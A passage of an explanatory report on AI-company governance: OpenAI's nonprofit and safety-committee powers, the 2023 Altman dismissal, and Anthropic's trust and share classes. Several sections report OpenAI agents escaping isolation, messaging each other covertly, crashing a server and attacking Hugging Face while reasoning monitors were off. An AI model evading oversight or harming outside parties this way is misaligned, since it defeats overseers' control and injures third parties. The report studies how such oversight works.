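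OpenAI continued to work with METR, although the three had feared it would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop. In November, it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside researchers.

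### People who leave without being dismissed

Most of the year's departures were not reported as dismissals. Besides Heidecke, OpenAI lost its ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, and its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, in 2026. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. People leave AI developers for many reasons, including better offers, so these departures do not show that anyone forced them out.

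A check on dismissals would not cover any of these departures. The board could at least use an exit interview, as with newspaper editors, to find out whether a safety officer had left over a disagreement about safety.

### Would a protected officer be useless or obstructive?

One objection to protecting a head of safety is that it could backfire. A chief executive who can't remove an officer may stop inviting them to meetings. The officer could also become obstructive, since delaying a release does them no harm and approving a dangerous one could ruin their reputation. A head of safety who works closely with the people building the models may learn about problems earlier and have more influence over the fixes.

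The worry about obstruction applies mainly to officers whom nobody can remove. Under the rules for banks, the board can still dismiss a chief risk officer who objects to everything. The chief executive has to persuade the board, which should not be hard if the officer's objections are plainly unreasonable. It will be harder if the directors can't tell whether the objections are reasonable, and few directors are experts on AI safety.

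Isolation is a more serious problem, because the chief executive can deprive a safety team of information, staff or computing power without dismissing anyone. Many supporters of independent risk officers therefore care as much about reporting lines and budgets as about job security. The studies of banks partly support this view. The strong risk functions in Ellul and Yerramilli's study had well-paid senior officers and active committees, and Aebi and colleagues found that reporting to the board was associated with better results.

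OpenAI has done the opposite by making Glaese responsible for both research and safety. If an AI developer's research division counts as a profit-making part of the business, the US guidelines for banks would not allow this. The arrangement may help the two groups work together, but it also means one person settles many of the disagreements between them. The Wall Street Journal reported that during the Hugging Face investigation, Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. Both concerns were reasonable, but the person who decides between them should not also be responsible for protecting the research.

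A committee that protects the head of safety also needs its own staff. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information will find it hard to judge whether a dismissal is justified, however strong their formal rights. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company.

Even a head of safety with a secure job and enough funding can act only on what other people notice and report. In May 2026, an OpenAI team saw that agents meant to be isolated from each other were exchanging messages, but did not realise how serious this was. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack and advised that there was no need to stop it. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests,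 according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

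## What can OpenAI's nonprofit block, and has it done so?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and the nonprofit's board kept control of both. On 17 November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but four days later it agreed to take him back. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has instead controlled OpenAI by electing the directors of a public benefit corporation, the OpenAI PBC.

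### The dismissal of November 2023

The board had six members at the time. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were founders who worked at OpenAI, Brockman as president and Sutskever as chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. Under bylaws dating from 2016, a majority of the board could add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The majority did not have to give notice or a reason, according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a copy of a WIRED article. Confino (2023) noted that Microsoft was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars but could not tell the directors what to do.

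Sutskever and the three outside directors formed a majority of four. Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in a Chinese business magazine, 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). The board also removed Brockman as its chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples.

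Nobody else had to consent, so the dismissal took effect at once. Over the next few days, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it, as did Murati, who was the first to sign although she had earlier complained to the board about how Altman managed the company.

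The board gave in on 21 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat, according to The Economist's article *Non-profit motives*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

### Why the board gave way

Many accounts blame the threat that staff and investors would leave. Verfassungsblog (2026), a website for legal scholars, attributes the directors' resignations to pressure from Microsoft. The earlier model of vetoes helps explain this. The directors had presumably wanted the same company under a different chief executive. They could choose that person, but they could not make staff stay. After the staff letter, the likely alternative to Altman's return was an OpenAI with hardly any employees. In that case, Altman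 would be doing similar work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no power over him. Even a director who distrusted Altman might therefore have preferred his return.

Other accounts blame the board's preparation. It published no evidence for its complaint, and it chose an interim chief executive who soon campaigned to bring back the old one. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, witnesses said that the board had followed bad legal advice. In *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, Atkins (2026) reports that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

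The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. In March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over the safety of OpenAI's products. It found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

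Testimony at the trial suggests why the directors may have found it hard to prepare. Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, not from the company's leaders, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. A board that hears little from management has trouble collecting evidence against a chief executive without alerting him. Toner's example makes the phrase "consistently candid" somewhat more concrete, but she gave it to the jury two and a half years after the staff had chosen sides.

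Better preparation would probably have helped the board. Murati and Sutskever, whose support it badly needed, both had concerns about Altman at first. If the directors had explained those concerns to the staff, fewer people might have signed the letter. But even then, no bylaw could have stopped Microsoft from hiring anyone who wanted to leave.

Musk's lawsuit challenged OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. The trial had ended by late May 2026 and did not undo the restructuring. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that the Foundation still held its special shares and its power over the PBC's directors.

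### How the nonprofit kept control in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. The nonprofit would have funded work in health care, education and science, with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had to at least tolerate the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

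OpenAI changed its plans for the nonprofit in stages. In February 2025, it was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover by Musk, according to Fortune (2025). In May, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would remain in control. In October, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 concessions.

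OpenAI's takeover defence and the protection of its mission rely on the same voting rights. The campaign group Not For Private Gain warned in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that if most of the nonprofit's directors are mainly loyal to the company, their power over appointments will chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Whether the voting rights protect the public or the management therefore depends on who sits on the nonprofit's board.

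The nonprofit gave up some of its authority in the restructuring. Before then, it could overrule the business's management on any subject. It was also supposed to govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The Foundation now has no special right to decide how AGI is used, beyond its powers over directors and safety.

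### Electing and removing the PBC's directors

Under clause 2 of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them. These rights come with a special class of shares, Class N, which works much like a golden share. They last as long as the Foundation holds the shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up.

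Clause 7 lists decisions that the PBC cannot make without the Foundation's written approval. They include changing its mission, selling the company or its material assets, issuing more Class N shares, and amending its governance guidelines. The PBC also needs this approval to create new shares that vote in director elections, except for one class of common stock, and to change its charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the Class N holder.

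The Foundation appoints the people who choose the chief executive, but it has no vote of its own to confirm the chief executive or the head of safety.

Clause 19 requires the Foundation to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a charter amendment that seriously weakens the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. He cannot veto any of these, so to stop one he would have to go to court or persuade OpenAI to drop the plan. An incomplete notice does not count, so the 21 days do not start while OpenAI is holding back important facts. The Foundation must also pay for experts he hires to review the plan.

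The memorandum describes the power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement explains that this is because the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The Foundation owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, and OpenAI's *Our structure* still gave that figure in June 2026. If the Foundation votes its shares against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of their combined 74% of the votes to reach the required 66.7%. Allies of the Foundation with slightly more than 7% of all the votes could defeat the attempt, so a single large investor might be enough.

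If the Foundation holds a fraction *f* of the votes and opposes a removal, the removal needs (2/3)/(1 − *f*) of the remaining votes. This is 83% if the Foundation has a fifth of the votes and 74% if it has a tenth. The Foundation could block every removal by itself if it held more than a third of the votes. This might happen one day, because it has a warrant (a right to receive more shares) that takes effect if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

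Shareholders who reached two thirds could remove three of the PBC's nine directors in one year and three more in the next. Only the Foundation can choose the replacements, so the shareholders' power is mostly a threat against individual directors. That threat might make a director who wanted to keep a seat more attentive to investors, particularly if the Foundation's stake shrinks.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive now?

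In October 2025, OpenAI also changed the vote required to dismiss its chief executive from a simple majority of the nonprofit's board to two thirds of the PBC's directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade news article based on court documents from the Musk trial. The analysis came from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk.

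Altman is the only employee among the nine PBC directors, so eight can vote on his dismissal and six must agree. Any three of the eight can keep him in office. The two-thirds rule would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, because all three outside directors wanted him to go, even though Sutskever's vote would not have counted. Dismissing a chief executive is now harder mainly because six people must agree instead of four.

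The Foundation may have another route to dismissal. It has 11 directors, and if it still decides by simple majority, six of them can replace members of the PBC's board. Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, would need the support of four of the eight outside directors who sit on both. The six could then remove three of the other four outside directors from the PBC's board, leaving five, of whom four support dismissal. This route needs two fewer shared directors than a direct vote, but it would require them to remove colleagues.

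Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) argued that the nonprofit could in theory dismiss OpenAI's leaders again, but that Altman had made this extremely unlikely because he now had much tighter control of the board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* similarly said the Foundation's directors largely defer to him. Both judgments are hard to test, because directors who defer to a chief executive behave much like directors who agree with him.

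### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

The Foundation has more direct power over what OpenAI releases than over who runs it. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Clause 9 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum puts the committee in charge of overseeing whether OpenAI develops and deploys models safely. It also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

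Under clause 11, the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. If the committee refuses a release, the public does not get the model, and the chief executive has no workaround comparable to an acting appointment. But OpenAI can still use the model internally, so a refusal does not remove every danger.

On matters of safety and security, Clause 8 replaces the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. OpenAI's directors must instead consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In theory, a director could not use the cost of a delay to justify approving a risky release. But a director who believes that humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors could approve the same release on the grounds that it serves the mission.

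Clause 3 ties the directors' duty to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not to the wording of its tax forms. That duty therefore doesn't depend on the tax form released in November 2025, in which OpenAI deleted the word "safely" from its mission. Critics have complained about the deletion, and The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* presents it as a sign of changed priorities, which it may be.

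Clause 10 bars the committee's chair from the PBC's board but lets him attend all of its meetings. He receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about safety. These rights would not have helped with ChatGPT's launch, because the executives did not tell the directors either. Clause 13 is more useful here because it lets the Foundation ask for access to the PBC's research, models and employees, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it reasonably needs.

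The scope of the approval right is unclear. Dismissing or reassigning a head of safety might count as an action "relating to safety and security", which could give the committee a say over the changes in OpenAI's safety posts. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority.

### Delays, and an attack before any release

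Kolter gave the best public evidence of how the committee works when he testified in the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain reports that he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

This suggests that the committee does more than approve whatever it is given. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, since a company that expects questions has a reason to do its safety tests early. But Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why, so the delays may have had little effect on OpenAI. A lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything management would find hard to accept.

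The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, so the committee could not have prevented it by halting a release. But the committee's general oversight also covers model development, so it could have set rules for such tests or perhaps required its approval for them.

OpenAI's staff dismissed the warning signs in late June, and had another chance to stop when agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company fixed the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. It later admitted that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone told the committee about any of this beforehand. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

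A committee of part-time directors cannot approve every experiment, and three days is not long to assemble them. But the committee could require staff to report any escape immediately and to keep the tests stopped until it agrees to restart them. This rule would also make staff less likely to treat an escape as a routine fault.

The committee's role in the release of Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, is nearly as unclear. OpenAI put Astra in its highest category of danger for cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework had not yet specified safeguards for that category, so the company paused some training and testing while it worked them out. It released the model in early September.

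The committee had the final decision on the release, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese technology site CNMO科技. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer reporters' questions about his views. The committee evidently did not block Astra, but it may have insisted on some of the safeguards first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had also failed to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control.

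### Two boards with nine members in common

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the PBC's. The other members of the safety committee therefore oversaw a company they helped to run. Clause 14 required OpenAI to have a second Foundation director who was not on the PBC's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring.

In July, OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both of its boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) presents the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. Taylor, who chairs both boards, praised their experience of using technology to change financial services.

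On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. He had pioneered a standard method of training language models at OpenAI, and left in 2021 to found an AI safety research centre. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

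His appointment probably makes the committee better at questioning OpenAI's researchers, because he knows the subject and has said publicly what worries him. He also wrote that the committee's other members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders took these issues seriously. He joined after the release of Astra, so the decision to release it is not evidence of how much influence he has.

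Critics of the restructuring wrote in *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreements, that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. To win a vote of the full board, Christiano and Kolter need the votes of four directors who also have duties to the PBC's investors.

Some of those directors have other ties to OpenAI's business. The two banks are OpenAI customers, and Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Clause 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides which directors count as independent.

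Someone who has run a regulated bank may understand independent risk staff better than most technology executives do, and directors who sit on both boards learn things about the company that outsiders would miss. But the overlap is most harmful when the Foundation has to refuse something the PBC has already decided, because most of the people judging the decision will have taken part in it. These directors must attend annual training on how to separate their duties, and under clause 21 the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

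### Staff and secrecy

The Foundation may not employ anyone to oversee the company. By September 2026 it had no chief executive of its own, and its first full-time employees, who arrived in March, worked mainly on grants and general operations. Lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was then worth close to $200 billion and clause 13 lets it demand staff and other resources from the PBC for free.

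Taylor offered a different explanation in the Musk trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC did the research and "ensures safety". The committee needs people who can check the PBC's claims, even if they do no research of their own. Taylor fairly described where the experts work, and building a second laboratory would be wasteful. Not For Private Gain objected that his answer left out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company.

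The agreements also require the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared by September. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when the committee had delayed models, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack and what resources it had. Christiano's own view that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" supports such requests.

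California's attorney general went further on 16 November 2026, when he sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack under state laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details and answered subpoenas mostly with material already public.

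OpenAI rejects this. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He said OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major AI developer had found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

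OpenAI has published a good deal about what its agents did but much less about what its directors knew and decided, which an outsider would need to know to judge the Foundation's oversight. The lawsuit may not make directors more open. The complaint quotes a sentence from Christiano's statement about the risk of losing control, attributes it to "current and former employees", and uses it against the organisation whose board he had just joined.

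### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI was considering a listing as soon as 2027, according to Dina. The Foundation would keep its sole right to appoint directors unless it agreed to give that right up, and clause 19 would require it to notify California's attorney general before doing so. Because the Foundation elects every director, a listed OpenAI would probably be a controlled company. Clauses 15 and 16 would still require an independent majority on the PBC's board and independent directors on its audit, pay and nominating committees.

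Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will both remain in force after a listing. The contract is harder to check, because investors and the public can read a listed company's charter but have not seen the contract's terms.

Selling new shares would also reduce the Foundation's stake. If the new shares made up 10% of the enlarged company, the stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%, and shareholders who wanted to remove a director would need about 87% of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold, instead of 90%.

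## Who can appoint and remove Anthropic's directors?

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. An outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders control the election of the other three through a special share that Anthropic created for its stock market listing in November 2026.

### The design of 2023

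The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for an early funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to redesign it and asked lawyers to look for weaknesses.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. The public has none of these powers, even though it would suffer much of the harm from an AI disaster. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust was meant to fill that gap by having people with no financial interest in the company choose most of its directors.

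The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds Anthropic's Class T shares, whose main right is to elect and remove some of the company's directors. It is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to pursue an aim rather than benefit particular people, as most trusts do. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's stated public benefit, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

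The trust acquired this right in stages. It could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It explained the delay by saying that a young company often works best when few people have to agree, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes in an untried design. Investors who joined from 2023 onwards also got the right to elect a director.

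Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees receive advance notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company or its business. The trustees can also ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. The right to notice gives the trustees less power than the OpenAI Foundation, whose written approval is required before certain decisions. Anthropic's trustees can object to a plan or threaten to replace directors, but they cannot veto it.

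### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Each serves a one-year term, so the others regularly decide whether to keep them.

Before appointing a new trustee, the existing trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The chief executive can therefore influence, but not veto, the choice of the people who elect most of the board that can dismiss him. The independent directors of The Times chose their successors in a similar way and eventually stopped defending their own veto. Anthropic's trustees could also stop defending their powers without anyone breaking a rule.

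A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglect their duties. The trust's founding agreement instead lets the company and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of it for long enough enforce the trust. They have reason to act against trustees who become reckless with the business, but little reason to sue trustees for being too passive, which is the failure that would matter most to the public.

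The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that only Shah, who chairs the trust, remained by October 2026. The other trustees were then Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security and joined in October. The fifth seat was empty.

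### Reaching a majority of the board

The trust's appointees to the board include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and now the lead independent director. On 14 April 2026 the trust added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority. Two months earlier, Anthropic had named Chris Liddell as a director. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a senior official in the first Trump administration, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026).

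Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before listing, says that the trust's directors make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. If one of the trust's four seats is empty, its three remaining directors cannot outvote the other three, so the trust has to fill its seats quickly to keep its influence. The board shrank to six people in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a software executive, left about five weeks after Narasimhan joined.

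### Five classes of shares

Until 2026, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the company planned to change this, partly to protect the founders against pressure from outside shareholders. A month later, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the plan.

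Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The company now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
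|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One vote per share, but no more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
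| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

General votes include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class T share does not count in those votes, and the Class F share gives no power over the trust's four seats. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the two powers should not be added together as if they were percentages of the same total.

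The limit on Class A votes would still apply if Amazon or Google sold its shares. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a sale would create more voting shares. But more holders would then share the same 49.9%.

The Class F share would give Anthropic's founders a majority of the votes however little of the company they owned, unlike the ten-vote shares common at other technology companies. This matters because each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million Class A shares per founder, including some stock options, or 1.7 billion in total, roughly 13% of the company's shares at the time of the listing. After giving away 80%, the founders would own less than 3%, and with ten-vote shares they would need about 9% to keep a majority.

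### How four founders can fill three seats

The founders own the Class F share through Founder LLC. Its members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, and four votes are enough to decide, although Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, describes this as control by seven people.

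If four founders agree on a candidate for one of the three seats, their 50.1% of the votes is enough to elect that person without any other shareholder's support. The Amodeis therefore need only two of their five co-founders to fill all three seats. Unlike Elon Musk at SpaceX, Dario Amodei cannot elect directors alone.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and split evenly over a candidate who receives 60% of the Class A votes. The Class F share would then also cast 60% of its votes for that candidate, so the Class A majority would decide the election. That 60% includes any votes from the founders' own Class A shares, which each founder may vote as they like.

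As founders leave, fewer of them are needed for a majority: four of seven, three of five, or two of three. If nothing else changes, two people could eventually direct more than half of the general votes in Anthropic.

The founders also have some influence over candidates through the nominating committee, which normally recommends people for the board. Anthropic is a controlled company, so Nasdaq does not require this committee to be independent of management. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust can still elect whomever it wants to its own four seats, but a trustee with little time might welcome a list of names from the company.

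### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with the arrangement and its technology would be more dangerous.

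The trustees could also make changes together with either the shareholders or the directors. They could act with the directors only until the trust could elect a majority of the board. Otherwise, the trustees might have chosen directors who would help them rewrite the rules in the trust's favour.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can now overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. If he is right, the trust's majority on the board is less secure than its number of seats suggests. His list of main findings does not specify how many employees would have to agree or exactly what they could change. The cover of the registration statement is consistent with his claim but does not confirm it. Class E shares give employees a vote on "certain limited matters", and the trust "generally" has authority over its four directors, which leaves room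 for exceptions. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, the Class T and Class F shares have separate conditions for amendment.

The protection that the employees' vote gives the trust would depend mainly on the threshold. An override that needed the consent of nearly all employees would be hard to use over an ordinary disagreement. If a simple majority were enough, a popular chief executive might get one easily, as the OpenAI staff's support for Sam Altman in 2023 suggests. Employees are not neutral judges of a dispute between their boss and a group of outsiders, and many own shares whose price might fall if the outsiders won. But Anthropic's staff might also side with the trust. Some joined because of the company's promises about safety, and they would know more than most shareholders about whether it was keeping them.

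The founders' new share of the votes could also affect the older failsafe, if that provision survives in its original form and Class F votes count towards it. If changing the trust required a fraction *s* of all votes, the founders would need (*s* − 0.501)/0.499 of the Class A votes. They would need about a third if the threshold is two thirds, half if it is 75%, and 70% if it is 85%. Their own Class A shares would count towards that. Before the listing, they would have needed support from far more of the other shareholders. If Class F votes don't count, the public and other holders of voting shares keep the power that the failsafe originally gave them.

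An override can influence the trust even if nobody uses it. Trustees who expect the founders and employees to reverse an unwelcome appointment have a reason to choose someone the founders will accept. The trust would still formally elect four directors, and outsiders would see no sign of disagreement.

### What happens when most of the founders leave

The Class F share can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. Libnanews explains that, under the final prospectus, Anthropic takes back the share without payment after a further 450 days. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the share's special votes.

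Holders of Class A shares would then elect the three directors the founders used to choose. The trust would keep its right to elect the other four, and that right has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This may slightly overstate the trust's power, because it would act only through the directors it elects. But the founders could no longer fill the other three seats or vote to overrule the trust.

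The trust's position would therefore be strongest after its creators had left, and it has less freedom while they run the company. If AI develops as quickly as Anthropic expects, the years when they run the company may matter most for safety.

The end of the Class F share would also create a staggered board with three-year terms, which would slow down a hostile buyer. But unless Anthropic's charter exempts the trust's own seats, the trustees could remove their directors only for cause, and might have to wait up to three years to replace one they had lost confidence in.

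The company has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who doesn't share Anthropic's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That would give only a little protection, since a PBC's duties are so loose.

### From the board to the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trust can only elect and remove directors, and the board decides who runs the company. If dismissal required a simple majority and the founders' three directors supported Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him for the board to dismiss him.

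If a director they had appointed refused to vote to dismiss the chief executive, the trustees could replace that director with someone more willing. They could also consider the chief executive's leadership whenever they filled a seat, even when there was no crisis. Either way, their influence depends on finding four people who are qualified to sit on the board and prepared to act against its best-known member. The founders' right to choose the other three directors does not prevent a dismissal, but if those three oppose it, all four of the trust's appointees must vote for it.

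After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The extra step between Anthropic's trustees and its chief executive does make an abrupt dismissal less likely. Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests, while the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman had no duty to increase profits. But Israel's answer was too confident, because four of Anthropic's directors could still decide to remove its chief executive, and employees could threaten to follow him to another company.

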